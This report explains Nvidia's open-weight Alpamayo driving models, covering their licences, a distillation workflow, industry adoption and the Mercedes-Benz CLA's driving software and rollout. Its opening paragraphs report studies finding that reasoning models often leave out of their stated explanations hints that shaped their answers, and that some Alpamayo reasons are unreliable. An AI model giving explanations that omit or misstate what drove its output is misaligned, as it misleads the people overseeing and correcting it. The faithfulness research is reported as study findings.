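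A more common test puts a hint, such as a suggested answer, into a question and checks whether the model's output mentions using it. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Young tested 12 models with published weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

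Hint tests check for influences that an explanation leaves out, which replacing the text can't reveal. In Alpamayo, the car's recent motion is an obvious candidate. A car might keep braking partly because it was already braking, even though its stated reason is the red light.

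## What exactly is open, and who uses it?

Researchers could replace Alpamayo's stated reasons because Nvidia publishes the models' weights, the parameters learned in training. Companies may now also build commercial products on those weights, but Nvidia keeps almost all of the training data private. The best-documented users so far are researchers. The largest plan for cars is a European fleet of at least 25,000 robotaxis, and on-road data collection for it will not start until 2027.

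### From Alpamayo 1 to Alpamayo 2 Edge

Nvidia released the weights of Alpamayo 1 in December 2025 and those of Alpamayo 1.5 on 19 March 2026. It announced Alpamayo 2 Super on 31 May and promised the weights for the summer. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 4 August, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026). Nvidia first gave the model's size as 32 billion parameters, but that counts only the backbone, and the action expert brings the total to 34 billion. Alpamayo 2 Super uses cameras on all sides of the car and can draw a box around the object an answer refers to.

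Alpamayo 2 Super is hardly better at driving than Alpamayo 1.5. In the scores NVIDIA published in August, Alpamayo 1.5 had a minADE of 0.916 metres and Alpamayo 2 Super 0.911. Their AlpaSim scores were 1.37 ± 0.10 and 1.50 ± 0.13. If those ranges are standard errors, the difference of 0.13 has an uncertainty of about 0.16. The larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, did better on LingoQA, a set of questions about driving videos, with 79.2 points against 74.2. Its extra parameters seem to help more with describing a scene than with planning a path through it.

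An older entry for Alpamayo 1.5 in Nvidia's model catalogue has the same LingoQA score but an AlpaSim score of only 0.81. Nvidia probably changed the driving test, not the model. If so, the published scores, which roughly doubled from Alpamayo 1 (0.73) to Alpamayo 2 Super (1.50), exaggerate the progress because Alpamayo 1 was scored on the older test. When each pair of models is compared on the same test, the gain is 11% from Alpamayo 1 to 1.5 and 9% from 1.5 to 2 Super, or about 21% in total.

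The newest model is Alpamayo 2 Edge, which Nvidia presented in October 2026 at GTC Berlin, one of its developer conferences. Nvidia built it to run in the car, whereas it had described every earlier published Alpamayo model as a teacher that runs in the cloud. The new model is designed to produce ten plans per second on Nvidia's DRIVE AGX Thor computer, according to *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026) from 凤凰网, a Chinese news site. On 1 December, Nvidia extended the model to farming, construction, mining and logistics vehicles and to several kinds of robot. Two days later, NVIDIA (2026) published a guide to using Alpamayo for robot navigation.

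### What a developer can download

| | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 2 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial use at release | No | No | Yes |
| Commercial use since August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code for running the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code for further training | Yes | Yes | Promised for soon after release |
| Full training data | No | No | No |

The original licence for Alpamayo 1 ruled out commercial use, although companies could ask Nvidia for a separate commercial licence. In August 2026, Nvidia put the whole family under OpenMDW-1.1, a licence for AI models from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. A company may now adapt the models, sell products based on them and distribute modified copies. It must include the licence and the notices of origin with every copy, and it can lose its rights if it sues over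 patents or copyright.

Some pages still carry the old licence terms. Nvidia acknowledges that parts of its documentation describe Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 as non-commercial, and points developers to the licence tags on the download pages instead. The chipmaker Renesas makes a similar mistake on its placeholder page *Alpamayo1.5-10B*, which names the new licence but labels it non-commercial.

The training scripts are in a public collection called Alpamayo Recipes and cover supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and quantization. Developers can use them to adapt a finished model, but can't repeat the original training without Nvidia's private recordings. Nvidia notes on its developer page that the public dataset contains only a subset of the data used to train Alpamayo 1.5. The public dataset has 1,700 hours and the model was trained on 80,000, so the subset is at most about 2% of the total.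 For Alpamayo 2 Super, it would be at most 1.5%.

Alpamayo's code is open source. Nvidia publishes it under Apache 2.0, a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. The initiative has not approved OpenMDW, the models' licence, so "open weights" is the more accurate term for the models. The driving data have a restrictive licence and are not open source in any usual sense.

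The press often blurred these differences at launch. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduces open-source AI models for humanoid robots, autonomous vehicles* (2026) described all the new models as open source, but the licence for Alpamayo 1 at the time prohibited commercial use, which an open-source licence can't do. Nvidia had encouraged the mistake by using "open-source AI models" in the headline of its press release.

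The terms for the models' outputs matter as much as those for the weights, because distillation relies on the outputs. Nvidia attaches no conditions to them and says developers can sell distilled models without asking permission. The dataset has a stricter licence, which allows development only with Nvidia technology. A carmaker that distils Alpamayo using its own recordings can run the distilled model on any chip, but if it uses Nvidia's recordings, it must also comply with the data licence.

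### One workflow, from old recordings to a new model

Alpamayo 2 Super is too large to run in a car. Its 34 billion parameters need 68 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but DRIVE AGX Thor has 64 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia measured the model's memory use with seven cameras at about 76 gigabytes on an H100.

In a data centre, the same model can search recordings, label them, teach a smaller model and check that model's work. Suppose a carmaker has 100,000 clips from its own cars and wants its in-car model to handle roadworks better. It could proceed like this:

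1. The developers ask Alpamayo 2 Super about every clip: "Do cones or barriers block part of the car's lane?" The answer is yes for 2,000 of them.
2. The model writes a reason for each of those clips, such as "Nudge left to avoid the cones in the lane", and draws a box around the cones. A reviewer can quickly see whether it found the right object.
3. AlpaJudge, the scoring model from Nvidia's reasoning challenge, filters out poor labels. If 200 of the 2,000 labels are wrong, and the filter removes 160 of those along with 90 good ones, 1,750 labels remain. Only 40 of them are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.3%.
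4. The developers train the small model on the clips, the remaining labels and the paths that the human drivers took.
5. They quantize the small model so that it runs fast enough on the car's computer.
6. They test it in AlpaSim on other roadworks scenes. Alpamayo 2 Super plans a path for the same scenes, and people look at the cases where the two models disagree.

The last step has a weakness. If Alpamayo 2 Super tends to miss a certain kind of barrier, its labels will leave that barrier out, and the small model may learn to miss it too. The two models will then agree, and nobody will look at the scene. Yu and colleagues found that a third of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons were unreliable in a sample with many unusual situations, so the carmaker would need some labels and tests that don't come from Alpamayo.

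Nvidia says automatic labelling shortens the work from months to days. The saving will be smaller for a carmaker that has people check many of the labels.

Alpamayo 2 Super can also output a basic manoeuvre, such as yielding or changing lanes. A carmaker with an older modular system could feed that into its existing planner without using the rest of the output.

### Downloads and research

Downloads have grown quickly. EV Magazine's *Autonomous Driving & Physical AI* reported that Alpamayo 1 had been downloaded 100,000 times, making it the most downloaded robotics model on Hugging Face. NVIDIA announced more than 400,000 downloads for the whole family at the end of May and more than 500,000 in early August. Its fact sheet listed more than 600,000 by the end of August.

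The 600,000 downloads do not represent 600,000 users, because one team may download a model many times, for example whenever it sets up a new machine, and many people who try a model never use it again. Marco Pavone, who directs Nvidia's research on autonomous vehicles, warns against presenting downloads or experiments as confirmed use in production cars. In August, Nvidia expected the first production vehicles with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027.

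Research papers are better evidence of real use. At least ten have tested, shrunk or sped up the released models, and several found serious faults. Researchers could not have done most of this work without the weights. For instance, the Uber researchers needed access to the model's internal calculations to replace a reason inside its cache. A company that only sells access to a model would not normally provide that.

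That study shows that Uber has done more than express interest in Alpamayo. Uber and Nvidia are also building a data factory, a system for organising and processing self-driving data, but it is based on Cosmos, Nvidia's more general family of models. Neither project uses Alpamayo to drive Uber cars.

JLR, another supporter at launch, has since joined the group around Halos SAFE, Nvidia's framework for collecting safety evidence. This suggests JLR is still interested in Nvidia's tools, but not that it will build a car with Alpamayo.

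### Who uses the software and who uses the hardware

Many more companies use Nvidia's hardware than its Alpamayo software. DRIVE Hyperion is a reference design for a self-driving car's computers and sensors, built around DRIVE AGX Thor. A carmaker that adopts it doesn't have to choose the chips and cameras and make them work together from scratch. But the carmaker still needs driving software, which can come from Nvidia, another company or its own engineers.

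Lambert (2026) reports in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* that Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack combines a reasoning model with conventional perception and planning. The name is confusing because Nvidia's fact sheet in August listed "Alpamayo is NVIDIA's self-driving stack" as a common error, yet by October the company was promoting a self-driving stack called Alpamayo. The stack is a complete driving system, and the open licence for the Alpamayo models doesn't make it open.

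The projects at GTC Berlin use different combinations:

| Organisation | Project | Hyperion | Alpamayo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt | Robotaxis in Europe | Yes | Alpamayo Stack |
| Volvo Cars | Door-to-door driving in future cars | Yes | Alpamayo Stack |
| Einride | Self-driving freight trucks | Yes | For training and validation |
| Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles | ID. Buzz AD, a self-driving van | Yes | None named |
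| TIER IV and Technical University of Munich | Public transport in Germany | Yes | None named |

Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing company, has the most ambitious plan. In September 2026 it agreed with Lucid on at least 25,000 vehicles capable of Level 4 driving, and a month later it chose Alpamayo Stack to drive them. Bolt and Nvidia will adapt the software to European roads and later put it into other makers' cars. The first cars are due to collect data in Madrid in 2027, at first without passengers and only if regulators agree. Germany and France come next. Lambert adds that the September agreement centred on a new Lucid platform whose first model has been delayed to 2027, so the fleet depends on unproven software and a car that is not yet on sale.

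Lucid also illustrates how little one can infer about a car's software from a hardware partnership. Its robotaxis for Bolt will use Nvidia's driving system, while its Gravity robotaxis for Uber in the United States use one from Nuro, an American self-driving company.

Volvo plans to combine Alpamayo Stack with its own safety systems. *Future Volvos Will Have Door To Door Autonomy Thanks To Nvidia* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the aim is to handle both highway commutes and city traffic. Einride, by contrast, develops its own driving software, Einride Driver, and uses Alpamayo during development, much as Nvidia originally intended. Volkswagen's van is a hardware platform that can carry various self-driving systems.

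Potter notes in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of these projects is running as a full commercial service yet and most still need regulatory approval. Nvidia's longer list of hardware partners, which includes General Motors, Toyota, BYD and Hyundai, is not evidence of Alpamayo adoption either, and Nvidia warns against confusing the two lists.

### Why Nvidia gives the models away

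Nvidia argues that open models give carmakers more control. A company can adapt Alpamayo on its own computers without sharing its recordings, and it keeps whatever it builds. It also saves the cost of training a large model from scratch. Nvidia adds that openness strengthens competition and makes self-driving cars safer and more transparent.

The company has commercial reasons too. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* says that Nvidia "gives the model away and sells the silicon". When good driving models are free, more companies can afford to develop self-driving cars, and nearly all of them need powerful chips, which Nvidia can sell them.

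Nvidia earns money first in the data centre. Each experiment with Alpamayo 2 Super takes a large graphics processor, and labelling or training on a whole fleet's recordings takes many. Nvidia earns from those chips whether a carmaker buys them or rents them through a cloud company, even if the project never leads to a car. Porsche, for example, is leading work on a system for the Volkswagen Group that turns fleet recordings into datasets and simulations with Nvidia's tools on Microsoft's cloud. Nvidia expects the system to cut repeated road tests by up to 90%. This is the seller's forecast, but it explains why a carmaker might pay for the computing.

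The second is the car, where the distilled models run on the DRIVE AGX Thor computer. A fleet of 25,000 robotaxis would need at least 25,000 of them. Nvidia can also offer carmakers its operating system, safety software and driving stack. Companies can build their own driving software starting from the free models or use Alpamayo Stack, and Nvidia's hardware is the easiest choice either way.

Alpamayo is part of a wider Nvidia strategy. Martindale (2026) reports in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* that Nvidia is encouraging companies to run open models on their own hardware, at a time when rental prices for its chips have fallen in Asia.

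### Dependence on one supplier

A carmaker could end up relying on Nvidia for the teacher model, the simulator, the training chips, the car's computer and the safety tools. If prices rose or Nvidia dropped a product, replacing them all would be slow and expensive. Mistakes in the teacher model could also spread. If five carmakers distil the same model and it misreads temporary lane markings, cars from all five brands may make the same mistake in the same roadworks.

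The licence doesn't tie the weights to Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia says nobody needs its permission to sell a distilled model. Renesas is preparing a version of Alpamayo 1.5 for its own R-Car chips, which compete with Nvidia's in cars, but Renesas's page for it is still a placeholder. Nvidia has tested Alpamayo 2 Super only on its own H100. Carmakers are free to switch to other chips, but for now they would have to do much of the work themselves.

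Companies can also use Hyperion with other suppliers' software, as Einride and Volkswagen demonstrate. Bolt will depend more on Nvidia because it is taking both the hardware design and the driving software from the company.

### Private training data

Without the full training data, outsiders can't check which countries, road users or kinds of weather are rare in it. They also can't tell how much similar examples in training contributed to a good test result.

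Nvidia advertises that Alpamayo 2 Super came first among nearly 40 models on the LingoQA benchmark, 23.2 points ahead of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. But LingoQA is one of 17 public datasets that Nvidia lists in the training data for Alpamayo 1.5. Training on a benchmark's practice questions is normal and doesn't mean that the test questions were included, but it does give a model an advantage over general models that weren't trained on them. Nvidia describes the training data for Alpamayo 2 Super in less detail, so it is hard to say how much of the lead comes from this.

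Nvidia could reply that a carmaker will adapt the model with its own recordings anyway, and that anyone can test the finished weights. That is a good answer for a company with a large fleet. It is less helpful to a university or small start-up, which can find a fault in the model but can't trace it to the training data or retrain the model without that data.

### Who has to make it safe

Nvidia leaves the final safety work to the companies that use the models. In its documentation for Alpamayo 2 Super, it calls for further testing of both individual parts and the complete system with data from the intended use. Developers are also responsible for checking that the model meets their industry's requirements.

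Nvidia has a practical reason for this, although it looks like Nvidia is taking the credit for a driving model while others take the risk. The car will use a smaller model and have different cameras, brakes and steering, and Nvidia can't test that car before it exists.

Nvidia does help with the testing. AlpaSim is free, and Halos SAFE links simulation, software and hardware tests, road tests and monitoring of cars in use, so that a regulator can trace each safety claim to specific results. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland helped develop the evaluation process. A large carmaker can probably manage the rest, but a start-up that downloads the weights takes on the same responsibilities with the same model and may not have a test track or a safety department.

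## What software drives the Mercedes-Benz CLA, and is it Alpamayo?

In the United States and Europe, the CLA's city and highway assistance runs on DRIVE AV, Nvidia's production driving software. The car does not run any of the Alpamayo models that developers can download. DRIVE AV may contain a smaller, related model, but Nvidia has made conflicting statements about this.

CLAs sold in China use different software. Mercedes-Benz works there with Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company it has invested in since 2017. Momenta's version of MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO has been available since the new CLA went on sale in China, so reviews by Chinese drivers don't apply to Nvidia's software. Mercedes-Benz has chosen Wayve, a British maker of end-to-end driving software, for another new model.

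Mercedes-Benz can combine these suppliers because the car runs the company's own operating system, MB.OS, which debuted in the CLA. MB.OS supports the driving functions and receives updates remotely, according to *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving* (Nordqvist, 2026).

### What Nvidia has said about Alpamayo in the car

Jensen Huang made the most direct link between Alpamayo and the CLA at CES. TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026) reports that he described two driving systems running in parallel, Alpamayo and a more traditional rule-based one. He also said that updates would bring newer versions of Alpamayo to the car. Turing Post, citing Nvidia's Ali Kani, also identifies the learned half of DRIVE AV as Alpamayo.

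Nvidia's written material is less consistent. In one version of its DRIVE AV product page, Nvidia says the Alpamayo model "is deployed on the E2E stack", meaning the end-to-end half of the software. In another, it mentions Alpamayo only as a set of models and tools for developing Level 4 cars. Soares takes a middle position in the S-Class post, writing that Nvidia refines and optimises AI capabilities such as Alpamayo's for production within DRIVE AV.

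Nvidia declared DRIVE AV to be in full production in June 2025 (Wu, *NVIDIA DRIVE Full-Stack Autonomous Vehicle Software Rolls Out*), six months before it released the first Alpamayo model. In August 2026, Nvidia still expected the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of the year or early 2027, so by that account the CLAs already on the road did not have one.

Most of the statements are consistent if "Alpamayo" in the keynote meant a smaller in-car model that Nvidia developed alongside the public ones. The demonstration car could have used such a model in January, since a prototype doesn't count as a production car. The feature Mercedes-Benz plans to sell in the US and Germany in 2027 could then be among the first production uses. This reading is plausible, but Nvidia has not named the CLA among the cars it expects to use a distilled model.

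### Is the Alpamayo Stack a new name for DRIVE AV?

The CLA's driving software, DRIVE AV, is probably Alpamayo. When Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz extended their partnership on 16 October 2026, they called the driving software Alpamayo Stack. According to *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026), it covers point-to-point city assistance, automated parking and active safety. Nvidia listed the same three functions for DRIVE AV in its January post about the CLA. Both descriptions also include a parallel safety system from Nvidia's Halos programme.

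The strongest evidence is on Nvidia's website, where the address of the DRIVE AV product page now leads to a description of the Alpamayo Stack as Nvidia's full-stack software for cars. But neither the page nor the reports of the October announcement mention a change of name.

The software may have changed along with its name. NVIDIA now advertises "in-vehicle reasoning AI" as part of the stack, whereas in its January post about the CLA it mentioned only end-to-end models that learn from driving data. The October announcement doesn't name any cars, so it leaves open which of these the CLA will have. Jörg Burzer, Mercedes-Benz's technology chief, described the city assistance system as something the companies had already built and the extension as work on what comes next.

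It could therefore soon be correct to say that the CLA runs Alpamayo, meaning the stack, even if the car never runs a model that outside researchers have tested. Their findings may not apply to the CLA. For example, Yu and colleagues found that a third of Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons were unreliable, but the CLA's software may not produce stated reasons at all. In a video on Nvidia's page, a voice speaks Alpamayo's reasoning during a drive, but Nvidia presents this as what the reasoning "could sound like".

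### Sensors and computer

MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO uses 27 sensors. Mercedes-Benz gives the number of each type, and heise online's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++* breaks down the ten cameras.

| Sensors | Number | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Front cameras | 2 | A wide-angle view nearby and a telephoto view of distant objects |
| Surround cameras | 4 | A view all around the car |
| Side cameras | 4 | Crossing traffic and blind spots |
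| Radar | 5 | Distance and speed of other objects, including in the dark |
| Ultrasonic | 12 | Objects within a few metres, mainly for parking |

The CLA has no lidar, which keeps the price down. It must judge distances from camera images and radar. Nvidia's Level 4 design for the S-Class adds lidar and backup computing.

The CLA's computer performs up to 254 trillion operations per second. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that all the driving software runs on a single DRIVE AGX Orin, an Nvidia chip from the generation before Thor. Mercedes-Benz still gave the 254 trillion figure in November 2026, on the same page as the 2027 launch date, so it apparently doesn't plan to wait for a faster computer.

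That is little computing power for a model like Alpamayo 1. Nvidia ran its 99-millisecond test on a workstation card that it rates at about 4,000 trillion operations per second. That rating is for 4-bit numbers and Orin's is for 8-bit ones, so the two aren't directly comparable. At 8 bits, the card manages about 2,000 trillion operations per second, eight times as many as the CLA's computer. If speed depended only on operations per second, a plan that took 99 milliseconds on the card would take about 0.8 seconds in the car.

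Even that estimate is probably too favourable, because Alpamayo 1.5 took 3.8 seconds per plan on a Jetson Thor before Li and colleagues sped it up. Thor is rated at 2,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, or roughly 1,000 trillion at 8 bits, which is about four times the CLA's rating.

A distilled model could be much faster, but the ones Nvidia has published are for newer hardware. Nvidia designed Alpamayo 2 Edge to make ten plans per second on Thor. With a quarter of the computing power, the same model might make two or three per second, and it would have to share the chip with the rest of the driving software. Any Alpamayo-related model in the CLA is therefore probably smaller, produces less text, or both.

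The inputs differ too. Alpamayo 1 uses four cameras and no radar, so Nvidia would have to adapt a distilled version to the CLA's cameras. The companies haven't disclosed whether the learned half of DRIVE AV uses the radar data or only the safety half does.

### Two driving systems in one car

DRIVE AV consists of two systems that run at the same time. The first, an end-to-end AI system that Nvidia trained on real and simulated driving, does most of the driving. The second is what Nvidia calls a classical safety stack, a conventional system that locates other road users and applies rules written by engineers.

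A learned driving model and hand-written rules make up for each other's weaknesses. The model can learn behavior that is hard to write down as rules, such as moving over early when parked cars line the street. Engineers can test a rule such as "never enter a lane if an oncoming vehicle would reach the same spot" case by case.

The safety system is part of Halos, though some coverage treats the two as the same. Nvidia says Halos also covers the chips, the development process, testing tools and support for certification. TÜV Rheinland has assessed DRIVE AV against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems, and Nvidia's in-car operating system, DriveOS 6.0, conforms to the strictest grade of the main standard for electronic faults in cars. These checks are useful evidence that a software crash or broken component won't make the car do something dangerous, but they don't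 measure how well the car makes driving decisions, such as when to turn left.

### When the two systems disagree

Suppose a delivery van blocks the CLA's lane and a cyclist is 40 metres ahead, coming the other way. The learned system plans to pass the van at 5 m/s (18 km/h), which would keep the car in the oncoming lane for five seconds. The cyclist also rides at 5 m/s, so the gap closes at 10 m/s and the two would meet after four seconds. The safety system plans to stop behind the van.

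Nvidia hasn't published the exact procedure for such a case, and the available accounts describe three different ones:

- **Switching.** Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" decides which system drives. If it isn't very confident in the situation, it falls back to the simpler rule-based system, and the car waits behind the van. If it is confident, the car follows the learned plan.
- **Choosing the better path.** RoboHorizon cites Nvidia's Tariq, who said that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, usually the AI's. Here the evaluator would compare both plans and should choose to wait, because the other plan leads to a collision.
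- **Checking.** heise online describes the learned system as the source of ideas and the classical system as the one that checks them. The classical system would predict the collision and reject the plan to pass.

All three can end with the car waiting, but they can fail in different ways. The first might leave a learned system unchecked when it is confident and wrong. The third avoids this, as long as the safety system detects the cyclist. But if the safety system can reject any plan, its errors also affect the drive. If it mistakes a plastic bag for a solid object, the car brakes hard unnecessarily and the driver behind may not react in time.

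The designers therefore have to set the confidence level the safety system must reach before it overrules the learned one. Nvidia hasn't disclosed that threshold, how the evaluator measures confidence, or how often the safety system steps in. The last figure would be especially useful for judging the learned system, which is far from ready to drive alone if it is overruled every 10 kilometres, but much closer if it is overruled every 10,000.

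A second system also helps less if both fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the learned system plans a dangerous path once every 1,000 kilometres and the safety system misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through once every 100,000 kilometres. But suppose half of the dangerous plans occur when low sun blinds the cameras, and the safety system misses half of those because it relies on the same cameras. Then a dangerous path gets through about once every 4,000 kilometres.

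Radar should make such shared failures rarer in the CLA, since sunlight doesn't affect it. Running both systems on a single chip makes shared failures more likely, because a fault in the chip could stop both at once. At Level 2, the driver is the backup in either case.

According to heise online, when a driver has to intervene, the car records the situation, people analyse the camera images and sensor data, and Nvidia simulates many variations of the situation to improve the software. This can correct mistakes that drivers notice in time, but it does little to uncover risks that nobody has encountered yet.

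### What the driver experiences

The driver starts the system with a button on the steering wheel while the navigation is running. The car then chooses lanes, makes turns, and stops and moves off at traffic lights. It also drives from the motorway into the city, where older assistance systems usually require the driver to take over. Ola Källenius, the head of Mercedes-Benz, said the car feels as if it were "on rails", according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026).

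The driver and the system can steer the CLA together, so a driver can move half a metre to the left to avoid a pothole and the system stays on. In many cars, turning the wheel switches the steering assistance off, and a driver who doesn't notice may believe the car is still steering. Shared steering should make small corrections easier and more common, which is good for a system that depends on human supervision.

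Nvidia and some of the press call this "Level 2++", which is not a level on the SAE scale. Källenius called it "a very sophisticated level two system", and heise online points out that the driver remains responsible despite the plus signs. If the CLA runs a red light, the law will generally treat the driver as having run it. Mercedes-Benz could still be liable for a defect in the car, but the driver can't excuse inattention by blaming the software.

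Nvidia offers driver monitoring that detects drowsiness and distraction as a feature of DRIVE AV. Neither its product page nor Mercedes-Benz's page about MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO specifies how long a driver can look away before a warning. This limit matters because drivers find it harder to supervise a system that works well. At 50 km/h, a car travels 21 metres if the driver needs 1.5 seconds to notice a mistake and reach the brake, and a driver who hasn't had to intervene for an hour may need longer.

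### What the Euro NCAP award covers

Euro NCAP, Europe's independent organisation for car safety tests, named the CLA its Best Performer of 2025. The car had the highest overall score of the 49 models tested that year, a record number. RoboHorizon reports that the CLA scored 94% for protecting adult occupants and 85% for Safety Assist, the category for technology that helps prevent crashes.

The overall Euro NCAP score is a weighted combination of four categories. Much of it depends on how well the car's body, seat belts and airbags protect people in a crash, which doesn't involve Nvidia. Software matters most in Safety Assist and in the category for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. These categories include tests of automatic emergency braking, lane-keeping support and speed assistance.

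Nvidia deserves some credit for those results because the CLA's active safety functions use its software. The published scores don't separate Nvidia's contribution from Mercedes-Benz's, so it is hard to say how much.

MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO can't have contributed to the award, because the rating covers only standard equipment and the feature was not yet on sale in Europe. The tests also measure emergency braking, which acts for a second or two when a crash is about to happen, rather than the decisions the city feature makes throughout a trip, such as whether to pull out around a van.

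## How far has the Mercedes-Benz rollout come?

In early December 2026, Nvidia's version of MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO was not yet on general sale. Mercedes-Benz planned to let selected customers in California, Stuttgart and Munich try it from that month, and to start selling it in the United States and Germany in the first half of 2027. Customers in China have had a feature with the same name since the end of 2025, but it runs on Momenta's software.

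### Dates for the car and dates for the feature

Jensen Huang said at CES that the CLA would be on American roads in the first quarter of 2026, while Nvidia said in a post about the car that it expected the driving feature by the end of the year. The two dates are compatible if Huang meant the car rather than the driving feature. A CLA can leave the factory with its cameras, radar and computer, and Mercedes-Benz can switch on city driving later with an over-the-air software update.

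Some coverage made the city feature sound closer to release than it was. In *Nvidia wants cars to think like humans*, McDee (2026) expected the CLA to ship with the feature in early 2026. The headline of CleanTechnica's *Mercedes Launches Parking Lot to Destination Driver Assist in USA* (2026) is in the present tense, but the article gives the American date as "later this year". Someone who bought a CLA in March 2026 for its city driving will probably wait at least a year for the feature to go on sale.

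In May, Mercedes-Benz set out its plans for Germany in *Point-to-point navigation* (2026). CBT News' *Mercedes-Benz to roll out urban assisted driving in Germany by end of 2026* (2026) named Stuttgart and Munich as the first cities. The table shows how the dates changed during the year.

| Statement in 2026 | United States | Germany or Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, 5 January | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
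| Nvidia's post about the CLA, January | By the end of 2026 | No date |
| Mercedes-Benz, 22 May | No date | Selected German cities by the end of 2026, nationwide by early 2027 |
| Mercedes-Benz, November | Early access in California in December, other states in spring 2027 | Early access in Stuttgart and Munich in December, launch in the first half of 2027 |

If the December programmes start on time, both companies can say they met their end-of-year dates, because some customers will be using the feature on public roads. But most people who read in May that it would be "available in selected German cities" probably didn't expect a trial for customers the company chose.

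The feature will also come to models other than the CLA. In *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, Bierenkoven lists the cars eligible for the Californian programme: the electric CLA from the 2026 and 2027 model years, the 2027 electric GLC, the S-Class, the GLE and the GLS. In Germany, Mercedes-Benz plans to extend the feature gradually across its cars and vans.

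### What American buyers can use now

CBT News reported in May that a "limited" American version was already available on the CLA for $1,950. That version is a separate, simpler package called MB.DRIVE ASSIST, not MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO. A Mercedes-Benz fact sheet and a review from the car-buying site Edmunds, *Mercedes' New AI-Powered Driving Assistant Could Change City Driving Forever*, describe what each package adds.

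| | Standard CLA | MB.DRIVE ASSIST | MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its distance from the car ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steers to stay centred in the lane | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changes lanes when the driver taps the indicator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Responds to traffic lights and stop signs | No | No | Yes |
| Turns at junctions and follows a route | No | No | Yes |
| Announced US price | Included | $1,950 | $3,950 for three years |
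| On general sale in the US in early December 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |

The simpler package is mainly useful on highways. In a city, the car can follow the traffic ahead, but if it is first in line at a red light, the driver has to brake. An owner who confuses the two packages might expect the car to stop by itself.

Consumer Reports' *Mercedes-Benz CLA EV First Drive* describes a version Americans can buy. The magazine borrowed a 2027 electric CLA with a base price of $50,500. Options, including the $1,950 package, and a $1,350 delivery charge raised the total to $67,155.

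The price of the full feature is less certain. Edmunds reported $3,950 including three years of updates, or about $110 a month. The part that MB.DRIVE ASSIST doesn't cover costs $2,000, or about $56 a month. SlashGear's *Mercedes' New CLA Makes Tesla Autopilot Look Dated* reported that Mercedes-Benz also planned monthly and yearly subscriptions. But Hogan's *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro* reported in November that the company had not announced a price for the spring launch, so Edmunds' earlier figure may change.

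DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that owners of cars with the right hardware will be able to buy the feature later and install it over the air. This should be simple for the CLA, since every car has the necessary sensors, according to Edmunds and J.D. Power. But Consumer Reports counts eight cameras instead of ten and lists the surround-view cameras as an option, so anyone buying a CLA now to upgrade later may want to ask the dealer to confirm that the particular car qualifies. Hogan reports that the electric GLC needs some hardware that isn't standard.

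Even with the full feature, drivers will have to keep a hand on the wheel in cities. In Hogan's test, the car often went about five minutes without a reminder when its camera detected an attentive driver and the traffic was simple.

Mercedes-Benz will allow hands-free driving only with another feature, Hands-Free Highway Assist, also due in the US in 2027. It works on certain highways at up to 85 mph (137 km/h) and can overtake slower cars by itself. It is also Level 2, so the driver still has to watch the road.

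### How approval shaped the European dates

In the US, carmakers certify their own cars and can sell a Level 2 feature without a government permit. The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, can investigate and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. In Europe, a national authority has to approve the feature first.

Germany's Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA) has now approved the system. Mercedes-Benz announced the approval on 20 November and said it was the first carmaker to receive one for point-to-point assisted driving (Ashby, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*). The KBA tested the system extensively before approving it, according to Hesse (2026, *Mercedes darf assistiert durch deutsche Städte fahren*).

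"Point-to-point" matters in that claim because other cars already have some city functions. BMW Group says that in Germany its iX3 can stop at red lights and drive off again. Mercedes-Benz's approval covers assistance along a whole route, including turns at junctions.

The KBA based its decision on UN Regulation 171, which covers driver control assistance systems (DCAS) like this one. Before the regulation existed, BMW needed a limited exemption from the KBA for the Motorway Assistant it introduced in 2023. According to BMW, a carmaker with a DCAS approval no longer needs exemptions and can offer its system throughout Europe and in other countries that apply the UN rules. The German approval could therefore help Mercedes-Benz launch the feature in other countries, although the company has not announced any plans for the UK.

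The updated DCAS rules take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Mercedes urban point to point driving in Sindelfingen* (Dickmann, 2026). Huang's European date of the second quarter of 2026 was therefore probably never realistic for city driving. The rules may also explain why Mercedes-Benz is limiting the December programme to selected customers in two cities.

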